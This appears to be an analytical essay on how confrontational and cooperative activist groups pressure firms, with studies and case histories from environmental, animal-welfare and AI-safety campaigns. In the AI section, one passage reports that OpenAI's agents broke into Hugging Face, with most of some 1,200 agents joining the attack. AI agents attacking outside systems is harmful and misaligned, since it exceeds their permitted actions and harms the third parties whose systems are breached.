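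It is hard to identify why the moderates' income rose after 1965, partly because one large donor changed its giving in the same period. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5 percent of the Ford Foundation's domestic program spending in 1965 to 40 percent in 1970. The increase coincided with new leadership, and program staff were also pushing for more support for racial justice groups. The largest grants went to the National Urban League and the NAACP, the two most moderate organizations on Haines's list. Such grants could account for part of the rise in the moderates' income, whatever the radicals did.

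But the Ford Foundation's choice of recipients also fits Haines's account. Greater Diversity News' *Funding a Social Movement* quotes a program officer who described Ford's preference for "rational" and "constructive" programs over "the man in the street." If the foundation feared unrest, it might have chosen the moderates for the reason Haines proposed, but its new leaders might also have chosen them for their record in law and education. Both explanations predict the same grants, so annual totals cannot distinguish between them. Letters and minutes from the time would be better evidence.

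### Which groups use which tactics

Studies of campaigns against companies provide some evidence of specialization. *Through the Mud or in the Boardroom* (Eesley, Decelles and Lenox 2021, first published in 2015) compared the tactics of different kinds of activists. Traditional activist groups relied on boycotts and protests, while religious groups and activist investors relied more on lawsuits and proxy votes, in which shareholders vote on a resolution about the company's conduct. Protests and boycotts were associated with more media attention, while lawsuits and proxy votes were associated with investors seeing the company as riskier.

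This fits the explanation that groups specialize because their costs differ. A group with committed volunteers can picket cheaply, and one that already owns shares can cheaply put a resolution to a vote. The evidence also suggests that the harm h in the models combines several kinds of harm, which different groups can inflict. A company that sells to other companies may worry little about bad publicity but a great deal about its lenders, so a religious group that owns shares could threaten it more than a louder group that owns none.

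Sarah Soule and Brayden King (2008), in *Competition and Resource Partitioning in Three Social Movement Industries*, examined why protest organizations specialize. In the American peace, women's and environmental movements, they found that organizations facing more competition adopted narrower goals and tactics. Specialization made an organization less likely to survive, except where a few large organizations dominated the movement. They argue that large general groups leave room for small specialists. A division of labor can therefore develop without anyone planning it, because groups compete for the same supporters. Most of the protests did not target particular companies, however, so the study cannot show whether the specialists helped each other win concessions.

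### Whether a partnership protects a firm

Kate Odziemkowska of the University of Toronto questions the bidding model's assumption that a threatened firm can find a partner if it offers enough. In the Academy of Management's *Interview with Responsible Research Paper Award Winner*, she describes a study of the dealings between 118 environmental groups and 500 American firms over 25 years. A group that works with a company its allies are attacking can lose standing in its own movement. She therefore expected attacks to lead to a partnership only when the rest of the movement accepted such partnerships and the firm had a reputation for keeping its commitments. She used 14 networks of environmental groups to judge how acceptable partnerships were, and the data supported her argument.

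This limits who benefits from the threat externality. In the privacy game, PrivacyPlus can take the highest offer without harming its relationships. If real groups refuse offers from firms they distrust, a badly behaved firm may offer the most for protection and still be turned down. The cooperative group then gains only from threats against firms it can be associated with without hurting its reputation. Baron's earlier model also predicts that cooperative groups end up with the more responsible firms, but in that model the reason is that those firms offer more.

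Since attacks can lead to partnerships, simply comparing firms with and without partners can be badly misleading. Suppose that 20 of 100 firms would each face ten protests a year without a partner, and the other 80 would each face one. Ten of the heavily targeted firms and five of the others form partnerships, and each partnership prevents 40 percent of the protests against that firm. Firms with partners then face an average of 4.2 protests a year, and firms without partners about 2.1. Partnerships appear to double the number of protests, although they reduce it.

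Odziemkowska and McDonnell tried to get around this problem in their study of 136 environmental groups and 600 American firms. They used differences in firms' and groups' willingness to collaborate that did not result from conflict between them. Hypothetically, a foundation might begin paying certain groups to work with companies. The resulting partnerships would not be a response to protests, so researchers could compare later protests more fairly. The method works only if the source of the willingness affects protests only through the partnerships. It would fail if, for example, the foundation's grants also left the groups too busy to organize protests.

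In one study, some partnerships between firms and activist groups reduced the number of protests, boycotts, lawsuits and other attacks that the firms faced. Conflict fell after a firm worked with a group that had good connections in the movement, or with one known for confrontation and for mobilizing the grassroots. Well-connected partners can pass on favorable information about the firm, and others take the approval of a combative group seriously. Criticism from outside the movement, including from the media, also declined.

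These results support the predicted shield but suggest an important change to the model. PrivacyPlus has no history of confrontation, but a group with such a history can apparently offer a firm better protection. If so, its endorsement should be worth more to the firm, and Greenpeace may gain an advantage that Baron and colleagues doubted from both confronting and cooperating with companies. Protests may fall because the firm has improved or because other groups have stopped asking for more after a mild agreement, so a drop is not necessarily good for the cause.

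Firms that concede to activists without a partner may attract more protest. According to strategy+business' *Sorting through Corporate Protest Tactics*, Eesley and his co-authors found that firms that had previously given in to activists were more vulnerable to boycotts and the most extreme forms of protest, while earlier responsiveness to investors protected firms from contentious proxy votes. The finding on activists is close to Baron and Diermeier's idea that a concession marks a firm as soft. It is compatible with evidence that partnerships protect firms if a partner's willingness to vouch for a firm provides protection that a concession alone does not. But groups also tend to return to targets that were already vulnerable, so the earlier concession may not have caused the later protests.

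### Whether threats raise what a partner obtains

The other main prediction of the bidding model is that a firm under threat concedes more to a cooperative group. The most direct evidence that Grandy and Hiatt discuss comes from an earlier paper by Hiatt, Grandy and Lee (2015) on American oil and gas firms and climate activism. When protests coincided with congressional hearings, which they treated as the moderate tactic, firms became less likely to concede to the radicals and more likely to respond to the moderates. The firms' decisions fit the model's prediction. However, a hearing raises the possibility of new laws, so the firms may have been reacting to Congress as well as to the activists.

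A 2025 study by Odziemkowska and Yiying Zhu examined how pressure from environmental groups affects innovation. According to the business school Católica Lisbon, the sample was the 500 largest American firms that 136 environmental groups targeted between 1988 and 2012. The researchers tracked patents in fields such as air pollution and alternative energy, and compared firms with similar histories of innovation and of dealings with activists. In *Friend or Foe*, a working-paper version of the study, they argue that confrontation increases the number of innovations more than cooperation does, because the threat of damage encourages decision-makers to take risks. Confrontation mainly produced inventions close to what a firm already did, while cooperation was associated with inventions that drew on less familiar knowledge.

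Both effects shrank when cooperation followed confrontation. Odziemkowska and Zhu suggest that firms under attack may seek a partner for legitimacy and have less interest in learning from it. If that is right, a threat can lead a firm to sign an agreement without making the agreement more productive. A firm that could find a partner without bidding against others could get the protection for less than the model predicts.

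Patents are an incomplete measure of what a cooperative group obtains. McDonald's needed no invention to stop using its foam boxes, and Odziemkowska's *Friend or foe?* reports that the company's work with the EDF eliminated 30 percent of its waste. The result therefore shows that one possible benefit of cooperation, new technology, was weaker in those cases, but not that cooperative groups win smaller concessions from threatened firms.

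Measures of a firm's conduct can also overstate what activists achieve. Altiorem's *The value of NGO activism* summarizes a study of 1,212 allegations by activist groups that 287 listed firms in 24 countries had made misleading environmental or social claims between 2011 and 2022. After allegations about the climate, firms reduced their direct emissions, but often by moving them to their supply chains. A study that measured only direct emissions would count this as a concession, though it may be worth little or nothing to a group that cares about total emissions.

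### Why cause is hard to infer

Activists choose their targets, and several groups often choose the same one. A dam planned for an important salmon river is likely to draw protests and objections, and would probably take longer to license even without protests. Grandy and Hiatt adjusted for plant size and for objections by government agencies, but they could not adjust for every difference between projects. Their comparison of two groups of states partly guards against this problem. If bad projects alone explained the delays, the combination of protests and objections should also have been associated with longer waits in states where regulators had little discretion.

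Firms also choose when to seek a partner. A company that has already decided to clean up its operations may want an environmental group to announce the plan with it. If other groups then protest less because of the cleanup, a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the decline to the partnership. Odziemkowska and McDonnell's approach handles this problem better because it relies on differences in willingness to partner that do not come from the conflict itself.

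Studies that count campaigns in newspapers can underestimate how often activists succeed, because they miss private negotiations. Suppose activists write to 100 firms, 60 give in quietly, and ten of the other 40 concede after public campaigns. The activists succeeded with 70 percent of the firms, but a researcher relying on newspapers would find 40 campaigns and ten victories, a success rate of 25 percent. Researchers can also miss a drop in protests if they start counting when a firm and a cooperative group announce an agreement, since protesters may already have held off during a year of negotiations. Cooperation between activist groups can also go undetected. Grandy and Hiatt found no sign in press releases or license files that protesters and objectors had coordinated, but a private payment of the kind PrivacyPlus makes to Stryker would not appear there.

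Researchers also disagree about what counts as radical. Grandy and Hiatt treat protests as the radical tactic, while Simpson and colleagues used peaceful marches as the moderate one in their experiments. Odziemkowska and McDonnell count lawsuits as conflict, whereas Grandy and Hiatt classify actions within official channels as moderate. A positive flank effect in one study may therefore involve tactics that another study calls moderate. Grandy and Hiatt also assume that groups with harsher tactics have more extreme demands, so their results cannot show whether regulators reacted to the tactics or the demands.

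Sources can disagree about which moderate group worked with a firm. Baron and colleagues say that Staples worked with Greenpeace, while Grandy and Hiatt, who cite them, name the EDF. In a large data set, such an error would credit the wrong group and could change how researchers classify the partnership.

The studies of partnerships are also not fully independent of each other. Odziemkowska and McDonnell's study and the one on innovation both cover 136 environmental groups, and all the partnership studies concern environmental campaigns against American firms. Any peculiarity in how the researchers recorded campaigns could therefore affect several papers. The innovation data end in 2012.

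Sudden events can avoid some of these problems because neither the activists nor the firms choose when they happen. *Bad Company* used the Deepwater Horizon spill to study how an industry's crisis affected groups that had already worked with it. A comparable event for studying threats and concessions would be the sudden collapse of a confrontational group for reasons unrelated to its targets, such as a large donor's death. If firms then offered less to the group's more cooperative allies, that would be good evidence that the group's threat had been raising those offers.

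## Case histories from environmental and animal campaigns

Statistical studies seldom capture what a company and an activist group told each other in private, or how one group reacted when another signed a deal. Court testimony, newsletters and interviews record some of this for a few well-known campaigns.

### McDonald's gives up the foam box

On August 1, 1987, the local group Vermonters Organized for Cleanup picketed McDonald's restaurants in Vermont. It objected to the chain's polystyrene foam boxes partly because manufacturers made the foam with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer. Within a week McDonald's announced that its suppliers would stop using CFCs. The EDF and other environmental organizations joined the packaging industry at a press conference to announce the switch to HCFC-22, a less damaging gas.

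The Citizens Clearinghouse for Hazardous Waste (CCHW), which coordinated a national campaign called McToxics from that October, wanted the polystyrene boxes gone whatever gas was in them. It criticized the EDF for appearing with the manufacturers. The environmental organizations replied that they regarded HCFC-22 as an interim solution. This account comes from *McLibel Trial Testimony on Polystyrene* (1994), the evidence that Brian Lipsett, a former CCHW research analyst, gave in London in McDonald's libel suit against two of its critics. Lipsett was describing his own campaign, but he is the main source for the private dealings between CCHW and the company.

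Part of the threat was legal. Berkeley, California; Portland, Oregon; and Suffolk County, New York, banned foam packaging. At a 1989 meeting, McDonald's vice president Shelby Yastrow gave CCHW a five-page list of places that had bans or were considering them. A leaked plastics industry memo warned that 49 states had or were considering restrictions on plastic products, and proposed spending at least $50 million a year on public relations.

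The 1989 meeting also produced a small bargain. Yastrow agreed to start recycling foam and to pay for local activists' flights to the company's headquarters in Illinois. In return, CCHW agreed not to picket the opening of the chain's 10,000th restaurant, in Dale City, Virginia. According to Lipsett, McDonald's refused to meet the activists after the restaurant opened. CCHW had already kept its side of the bargain and had nothing left to withhold. PrivacyPlus is in the same position in the bidding game after it has paid for Stryker's campaign.

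The recycling program grew from one restaurant to 1,000. Robert Langert, the company's director of environmental affairs, admitted at the trial that it "did not turn out well", according to the transcript on McSpotlight (1994). Customers had trouble recognizing the foam and threw it away with food and paper still attached. Storage and collection were also difficult.

By then McDonald's and the EDF had formed a joint task force to cut the company's waste. Langert testified that it began in late 1990, but Kellogg's report on a talk Langert gave at the University of Michigan dates it to 1989. Either way, the grassroots campaign had already been running for more than a year. The EDF would accept no money from McDonald's, and McDonald's did not have to follow the EDF's advice. Jackie Prince, an EDF scientist on the task force, said the EDF worried about how other environmental organizations would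 see the partnership, and that its scientific reputation would suffer if the work produced nothing.

In the task force's third month, McDonald's planned to extend foam recycling nationwide. A teaching case from WDI Publishing reports that Fred Krupp, the EDF's director, told the president of McDonald's USA that he would publicly refuse to endorse the program. The EDF had no pickets, but McDonald's had made the group's disapproval newsworthy by inviting it in. In the bidding game, a cooperative group can offer only a reward, but here the partnership also let the EDF threaten the company.

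On November 1, 1990, McDonald's agreed to stop using foam for sandwiches in its American restaurants. Lipsett noted that the company was still using foam in Bavaria in 1991. The task force later listed 42 more measures, and by the end of the collaboration McDonald's had saved about $1 million. Under a model that measures reform by the revenue a firm gives up, some of this work would not count as a concession.

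### Who got the credit, and what the deal protected

The dispute over credit began within a week. *The New York Times* had reported that the EDF changed the company's mind. Montague (1990), in *McDonalds Caves In to Pressure from Kids*, replied that the company had brought in the EDF only "when the jig was up". CCHW, which later became the Center for Health, Environment and Justice (CHEJ), still held this view decades afterward. According to CHEJ (2018), children who had protested at their local restaurants were angry that the EDF did not share the credit, including a photograph in *People* magazine.

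McDonald's had its own reason to credit the EDF. Langert said that the company did not want people to think it was "caving in" to environmental interests. Taking a scientific organization's advice was less likely to make the company look soft than conceding to a campaign. In the invented example earlier, donors divided the credit, but here the firm also influenced the division, and it preferred the group that had not threatened it. Yet Kellogg writes that the McToxics campaign and a seven-year-old's appearance on the *Today* show helped convince McDonald's executives that they had to deal with the company's waste.

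The credit was valuable to the EDF. It went on to work with UPS and a substantial share of the hundred largest American companies, according to Legal Planet's *Green Groups and Corporate Sustainability*, and it kept its rule against taking money from corporate partners. CCHW and the local groups bore the cost of three years of campaigning, and none of the accounts mentions the EDF paying them. The EDF therefore benefited from a threat externality. CCHW campaigned without the EDF's help because it wanted the boxes gone and did not depend on the donations a victory might bring.

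The partnership did not protect McDonald's on other issues. In April 1993 the Beyond Beef Coalition targeted the chain in a campaign to reduce beef consumption. Hart's business school case *McDonald's (C)* describes the company's struggle to respond without damaging the reputation it had gained through the EDF. McDonald's also faced more pressure over foam. In 2012 As You Sow, a shareholder advocacy group, got the company to drop foam cups for hot drinks in the United States. In May 2017 the group's proposal to phase out foam altogether won 32 percent of the shares voted, and McDonald's later promised to end foam packaging worldwide by the end of 2018.

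Critics of McDonald's switch from foam to paper cited a study that favored foam, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Impact Studies Rouse Debate* reported that the study had not examined the type of wrapper McDonald's was adopting. Richard Denison, an EDF scientist, redid the calculation for that wrapper, which weighed a third as much as a paperboard box, and found that it used less energy and produced less pollution and waste than foam. Denison was not neutral, since he had worked on the switch, but a campaign of pickets alone would have had more trouble answering the criticism.

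### Greenpeace changes roles at Asia Pulp and Paper

Greenpeace both threatened and bargained with Asia Pulp and Paper (APP), whereas different organizations took those roles at McDonald's. In 2009 thirteen Greenpeace activists chained themselves to cranes at APP's main port, and four of them held one crane for 27 hours, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Greenpeace protects Indonesian forests against Asia Pulp and Paper, 2009-2013*. Greenpeace then targeted APP's customers, including Mattel, the maker of Barbie dolls, because the printers of Mattel's packaging in China bought from APP, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Greenpeace campaign targets Mattel* (2011). Staples and Office Depot had already stopped buying APP's paper.

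Shareholders of Asia Pulp & Paper (APP) met Greenpeace executives in early 2012. Aida Greenbury, APP's head of sustainability, recalled in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Asia Pulp & Paper and Greenpeace* that she had walked in thinking Greenpeace was an evil organization bent on destroying the company. A third party then helped APP analyze Greenpeace's demands. In February 2013 APP promised to stop clearing natural forest on its own and its suppliers' land, manage peatland better and settle conflicts with local communities. Greenpeace suspended its campaign and spent the next five years advising APP on how to carry out the policy.

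The Rainforest Action Network (RAN) did not suspend its own campaign. After Staples decided to buy from APP again, RAN activists protested at a Staples store in El Cerrito, California. Lafcadio Cortesi, RAN's Asia director, said that companies carry out their promises more thoroughly if the reward comes after independent checks. According to the Environmental Paper Network's *Forest Advocates to Staples*, RAN and Greenpeace had endorsed the same list of performance targets for APP. They disagreed over whether a customer should return before APP had finished the work.

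The order of events complicates the claim by Baron and colleagues that RAN's pressure strengthened Greenpeace in its dealings with Staples. The El Cerrito protest was a response to Staples' decision to resume buying, so it cannot have caused that decision. RAN's earlier reputation may have influenced Staples, and the protest may have made the company more careful about monitoring APP afterward. But Staples probably agreed to work with Greenpeace when it resumed buying, in which case the model fits only if Staples was anticipating RAN's reaction.

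In December 2014 Cortesi told Publishers Weekly (2014) that APP had stopped clearing natural forest for pulp but still had a long way to go. That year the Rainforest Alliance, at APP's request, evaluated the company's progress and visited 21 of its 38 supplying concessions. Meanwhile Greenpeace turned its criticism on APRIL, APP's largest competitor, which was still pulping rainforest. APRIL eventually made a no-deforestation commitment too. This matches the bidding game, in which the confrontational campaign targets the firm without a partner, though here Greenpeace was both partner and confrontational campaigner.

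Greenpeace ended its engagement with APP in May 2018. After the Associated Press reported on APP's links to other companies, Greenpeace examined satellite images and ownership records. It concluded that companies linked to APP and its parent, the Sinar Mas Group, had cleared almost 8,000 hectares of forest and peatland since 2013. One of them, owned by employees of a sister company, had cleared nearly 3,000 hectares. APP replied that it had no control over the land and that Greenpeace was extending the agreement to the rest of the group, according to Eco-Business' *Greenpeace breaks up with APP after investigation links paper firm to deforestation*.

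The area was less than 2 percent of the half million hectares that APP claimed to have conserved. Greenpeace objected mainly to links that APP had not disclosed. Five years of advising the company had not revealed these links before journalists investigated, perhaps because the advice concerned land that APP acknowledged as its own or its suppliers'. A cooperative group can miss this kind of evasion if it checks only what its partner discloses.

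Greenpeace held back its own campaign during the engagement, so the deal gave APP partial protection for five years, until the engagement ended. In August 2018 Greenpeace urged customers and investors to cancel their contracts unless both APP and APRIL did more to fulfill their commitments. A group that has taken credit for a deal has a particular reason to end it publicly, because supporters may blame the group for the partner's conduct. Eco-Business' *Forest promises pulped* reports that Greenpeace, in a critique ten years after the original pledge, said APP's commitment had "unravelled" since 2017.

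### A truce with a whole industry in the Canadian boreal forest

Greenpeace had also campaigned over Canada's boreal forest, the belt of northern conifers that supplied the tissue maker Kimberly-Clark. In May 2010, it and eight other environmental organizations signed the Canadian Boreal Forest Agreement with 21 member companies of the Forest Products Association of Canada. The companies suspended new logging on nearly 29 million hectares of caribou habitat, out of some 72 million hectares the agreement covered. Greenpeace, Canopy and ForestEthics suspended campaigns that urged customers not to buy from the companies. The two sides were then supposed to agree on permanent protections to recommend to governments.

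This bargain solved one problem in the bidding game, because the groups that could hurt the companies signed the agreement. But the industry bargained as a bloc, so the companies did not have to outbid each other for protection, and those that were slow to agree to new reserves got the same truce as those that were eager. An environmental group that wanted to campaign against one company had to break the truce or leave the agreement.

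Greenpeace left the Canadian Boreal Forest Agreement in December 2012, accusing one signatory, Resolute Forest Products, of building logging roads in off-limits areas. The following March it admitted that the accusation was wrong and apologized, but it did not rejoin. Canopy left in April 2013, complaining that nearly three years of talks had produced no new forest protection. That spring the remaining environmental members stopped working with Resolute, and Resolute sued Greenpeace for defamation.

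Greenpeace left over a claimed breach, and its error shows how hard it can be for a partner to verify what is happening in a remote forest. Canopy left over the slow pace. The campaigns against the companies had ended at once, while the permanent reserves depended on further talks and on provincial governments that had not signed. The suspension of logging was a real concession, but once the campaigns stopped, the companies had less reason to hurry toward a permanent one. RAN's complaint about Staples was similar.

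Credit and costs were also shared differently than in the McDonald's case. All nine organizations could claim the agreement as their own, and one of them, the Ivey Foundation, was a grant-maker that supported conservation. Including a donor can help groups with different styles stay together, but it did not prevent the split. First Nations, many of whom live in the forest and have rights to it, objected that the companies and environmental groups had negotiated without them. The agreement therefore left out people who had a stronger claim than the environmental groups to decide what happened to the land.

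### Cage-free eggs and the Open Wing Alliance

Campaigns for cage-free eggs are probably the most organized example of several groups pressing the same firms. Animal groups ask restaurants, grocers and food manufacturers to promise to buy only cage-free eggs by a set date. They usually approach a company in private first and campaign against it if it refuses. Some groups, such as the International Council for Animal Welfare, use harsher methods, occupying corporate offices and shouting down customers in stores.

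The Humane League, an American group, founded the Open Wing Alliance to coordinate this work. The alliance now has 84 member organizations in 72 countries, and The Humane League says it publicly ranks companies each year on their progress. An alliance can make a company's protection from further campaigns more reliable, because the company can deal with one set of demands and expect many groups to stop campaigning once it complies. The annual ranking also keeps up the threat after a company has signed. In its public counts, the alliance credits the pledges to the whole movement, although members can still claim their own victories.

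Much of the money for this work has come from donors who care about the campaigns' combined results, including Open Philanthropy, a large funder of corporate campaigns for farm animals. Such a donor can pay for both negotiation and protest, regardless of which organization announces the pledge.

PETA had earlier tried to combine the roles within one organization. It bought shares in McDonald's, Burger King and other chains so that it could back its negotiations with the threat of a shareholder resolution. According to Baron and colleagues, it worked with McDonald's on animal welfare for nine years, then ended the truce in 2009 with a campaign called "McCruelty". PETA wanted the chain's suppliers to kill chickens with gas, a method that Burger King had agreed to favor, and thought that McDonald's was falling behind its rivals. The concession that had secured the truce in 2000 was no longer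 enough once competitors had gone further.

According to the alliance's figures, companies had fulfilled 92 percent of the cage-free pledges due by the end of 2024 as of July 2025, up from 89 percent a year earlier (Sarfas, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*). Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* reports that 1,147 companies had such pledges and that 45.7 percent of American laying hens were living without cages.

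The 92 percent figure is a share of companies, so a small bakery chain has the same weight as a giant grocer. A reader of Carley Betts's post on the report suggested counting hens or eggs instead. If nine companies that each buy a million eggs keep their pledges and a tenth company that buys 100 million does not, 90 percent of the companies have complied, but 100 million of the 109 million eggs still come from caged hens. The figure also leaves out pledges due in 2025, the deadline many American companies chose.

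What counts as fulfilling a pledge has also become more complicated. The Open Wing Alliance (2026) celebrated Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs more than 4,900 shops in airports and stations, for reaching 100 percent cage-free sourcing. In Asia, however, only 62 percent of the supply was physically cage-free, and the company used egg credits, which pay for cage-free production elsewhere. Credits may improve the lives of as many hens, but the eggs on the shelf can still come from cages.

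The pledges do not account for all of the change. The European Union banned the traditional battery cage from 2012, and ten American states have banned cages for laying hens or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* therefore warns that peaks in corporate commitments do not prove that campaigns caused them. A company that sells eggs in several of these states may pledge to do nationally what the law will soon require in many places anyway. Pledges may also make such laws easier to pass, since a company that has already paid to change its supply has less reason to oppose a law that binds its competitors.

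### Whether reforms entrench the industry

Abolitionists in the animal movement want to end the use of animals for food, and many of them object to cage-free campaigns. Their moral objection is that if hens have a right not to be farmed, activists who ask for better barns accept the wrong that the movement exists to oppose. Their strategic objection bears more directly on whether the groups help each other. Customers who feel guilty about eggs may stop worrying when they see kinder treatment promised on the carton, and a company with an animal group's approval can present itself as part of the solution. Farmers who have borrowed to build new barns also have more to lose if the public turns against eggs.

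Gary Francione, a law professor and prominent abolitionist, has argued that many reforms mainly make animal farming more efficient. PETA's campaign for gas killing is an example, since PETA told companies that the method would save them money. In the bidding game, such a reform has a negative cost to the firm, which might have adopted it without a threat.

Groups that seek reforms reply that abolition is not achievable at the current level of public support, so an abolitionist campaign against an egg buyer would leave the hens in their cages. Cage-free eggs also cost more to produce, which should reduce either sales or profits. An activist who opposed cage-free campaigns for about six years writes in *The Radical Welfarists vs. the Moderate Abolitionists* that this argument first changed their mind. The activist had worried that the end of battery cages would deprive campaigners of their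 most shocking footage, and now admits that this worry was hard to reconcile with the claim that cage-free housing was no real improvement.

The essay's main argument draws on hundreds of hours of interviews and focus groups with meat eaters, which its writer helped run. The writer found that meat eaters sort animals into categories such as pets, pests and food, and see no contradiction in treating them differently. On this view, a ban on greyhound racing would abolish an industry without making people care about chickens, while a modest reform for hens asks people to give moral weight to an animal they regard as food. California's Proposition 12, which banned the sale of products from hens kept in battery cages and breeding pigs kept in gestation crates, won 7.5 million votes. The writer guesses that at least 7 million of those voters had never before acted as if farmed animals mattered,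 and expects some of them to go further to stay consistent.

The interviews are reasonable evidence of how people think about animals, but they do not show that people who vote for a reform later support a bigger one. The figure of 7 million is a guess, and someone who voted for a reform could equally feel that the matter was settled. The Rennes experiment described earlier gives the reformers some support, because an appeal to give up animal products made people less willing to sign a petition against intensive chicken farming. To learn whether cage-free rules lead to further change, researchers would have to track egg consumption and support for further reforms in places that adopted the rules and in similar places that did not.

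Reformers and abolitionists also disagree about tactics. An abolitionist told the writer that activists should not learn to take drastic action for so small a demand. The writer thinks this is backwards, because disruption alienates people most when they find the demand extreme. On this view, a group should use its harshest methods on issues where the public already largely agrees with it, such as battery cages. This suggests that the most effective threat to egg buyers will come from groups with moderate demands and confrontational tactics. Abolitionists have less reason to stop when a company gives in, but those in the essay mostly address the public or seek new laws, so they seldom interfere with deals between reform groups and companies.

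### What one group fewer would have changed

Grassroots groups had pressed McDonald's for more than a year before the task force began, so the EDF cannot have started the company's search for an answer to its waste problem. The cases also reveal private coordination and promises. In a count of protests, the truce over the Dale City restaurant would appear only as the absence of a picket, and the public knows about it because a campaigner testified in a libel trial. Greenpeace and RAN were on opposite sides of the Staples decision, but their joint endorsement of targets for APP shows that they had cooperated on what APP should do.

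It is much harder to say whether McDonald's would have dropped foam without the EDF. Wendy's and Burger King had announced that they would not use it, and neither had a comparable partnership. But McDonald's was preparing to expand recycling when Krupp refused to endorse it, so without the EDF the company might have spent years on a program that its own manager considered a failure.

Lipsett thought that without the McToxics campaign, McDonald's would probably have kept foam in the United States, as it did in other countries. The comparison is useful because the same company faced the same choice with and without the pressure. However, American restaurants also faced local bans and had the EDF's advice. Most of these differences occurred together, and the campaign helped cause some of them. Without CCHW, there would probably have been fewer bans, and McDonald's might not have had its reason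 for seeking a partner.

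## Insider organizations and protest groups around AI companies

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, face groups much like the EDF and CCHW. Most of these groups fear that future AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Insider organizations rely on access to the companies or expert influence, while protest groups rely on numbers and publicity.

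### What each group asks for

| Group | Main demand | Usual tactics | Access to AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Independent measurement of what AI systems can do | Testing models and publishing results | Models, sometimes before release |
| Apollo Research | Independent testing for deceptive behavior | Testing and joint research | Models, sometimes before release |
| ControlAI | A ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) | Advertising, briefing lawmakers | None needed |
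| The Midas Project | Openness, and companies that keep their safety promises | Investigation and exposure | None |
| PauseAI | A treaty pausing the most advanced AI development | Lawful protest, local organizing, letters to politicians | Little |
| PauseAI US | The same kind of treaty | Lawful protest, lobbying, public criticism of individuals | Little |
| Stop AI | No artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work | Blockades, hunger strikes, disrupting events | None |

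METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and Apollo Research, founded in London, come closest to the EDF's role at McDonald's. They work on the companies' own products and need the companies' permission. METR has said it takes no payment for its evaluations, although it has accepted free use of models and computing credits. Its access can give it facts that outsiders cannot get. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, programs that act with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

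ControlAI makes a radical demand but uses polite tactics. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, it grew out of an AI startup, holds no demonstrations and is best known for getting British MPs and Lords to sign a statement on the risk of extinction. The Midas Project is a watchdog. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reports that its head, Tyler Johnston, caught an industry advocacy group paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear the industry's critics. Johnston did this without a protest or an invitation from the company. The political committee linked to the advocacy group replied that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge, and ended the contract.

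Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. According to PauseAI, Stop AI's two founders started their group the following year because PauseAI's leaders would not let them carry out illegal protests. Stop AI's members have since blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and heckled speakers at events held by people who also worry about AI, so the group confronts insider organizations as well as companies.

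### How PauseAI describes its place

In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI leaders da Rui and Fournes borrow a theory of the division of labor from the movement strategist Bill Moyer, who held that a lasting movement needs people in four roles. Citizens understand the problem and treat concern about it as normal. Reformers work inside institutions, and da Rui and Fournes include among them ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafts treaty proposals. Rebels force the issue onto the agenda through defiance. Change agents, the role PauseAI claims, organize concerned citizens into a constituency that politicians can count.

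Da Rui and Fournes know that most readers would class PauseAI as a rebel because it holds protests. They say the protests are meant to show how many people care and how much. In their account, a pause needs a public mandate, agreement among experts and leaders, willing governments in several major powers, a technical plan for enforcement, and the capacity to act quickly after a triggering event. PauseAI works on the public mandate, government willingness and the capacity to act quickly, and leaves the rest mostly to policy groups and experts.

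PauseAI US describes a different route to the same treaty. It expects most of its benefit to come from shifting the Overton window, the range of positions people regard as respectable, and so making moderate safety measures more achievable. This is a deliberate attempt to produce a positive radical flank effect through demands. Simpson and colleagues found little evidence that demands have this effect, but their participants read about the groups only once, while PauseAI US hopes to make its demand familiar over years.

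The protest and policy groups cooperate. According to PauseAI, PauseAI UK and ControlAI planned a joint London launch party for a book on AI risk by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both PauseAI and ControlAI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside unions and religious organizations. PauseAI UK leaves the wording of a treaty to groups such as MIRI. METR and Apollo Research have less to gain from appearing beside protesters, because they depend on the companies' cooperation.

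### Who has money, and from whom

PauseAI, a network in more than 15 countries, has operated since 2023 on a total budget of slightly less than $600,000, or at most about $200,000 a year, according to Da Rui and Fournes. In June 2026 they said the money would last until October. They asked for $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to carry out their plan, or $3.5 million to hire many more organizers and run paid campaigns.

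PauseAI US raises money separately. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, its director, Holly Elmore, projected a budget of $440,000 for the year, nearly three-quarters of what PauseAI had spent in three years. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, and PauseAI could pay for it only until the end of June 2026. PauseAI UK published an appeal that spring and reported raising about £5,000, enough to run for 18 days.

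Insider organizations can raise much more money than protest groups. In 2024 METR announced about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which gathers large gifts from wealthy donors. That is at least 28 times PauseAI's three-year total, though the comparison is crude because METR hires engineers whom AI companies also want, while PauseAI relies on volunteers. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) calls grassroots groups "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the field and says a lack of money makes them too cautious to act when they have the chance. Gates used to run such a group, and most of the organizations in the roundup wrote their own descriptions. The figures show that protest groups have less money, but whether they need more depends on what they could achieve with it.

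Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest donor to AI safety work, according to Transformer, which it also funds. The foundation has supported pressure on companies before, when it helped pay for the cage-free egg campaigns. No donor appears to fund both insider organizations and protest groups in AI on a similar scale. ControlAI's strategy document includes more than 500 words of criticism of the foundation, and Elmore has also criticized it publicly. Such criticism may be a cause of the funding gap, a result of it, or both.

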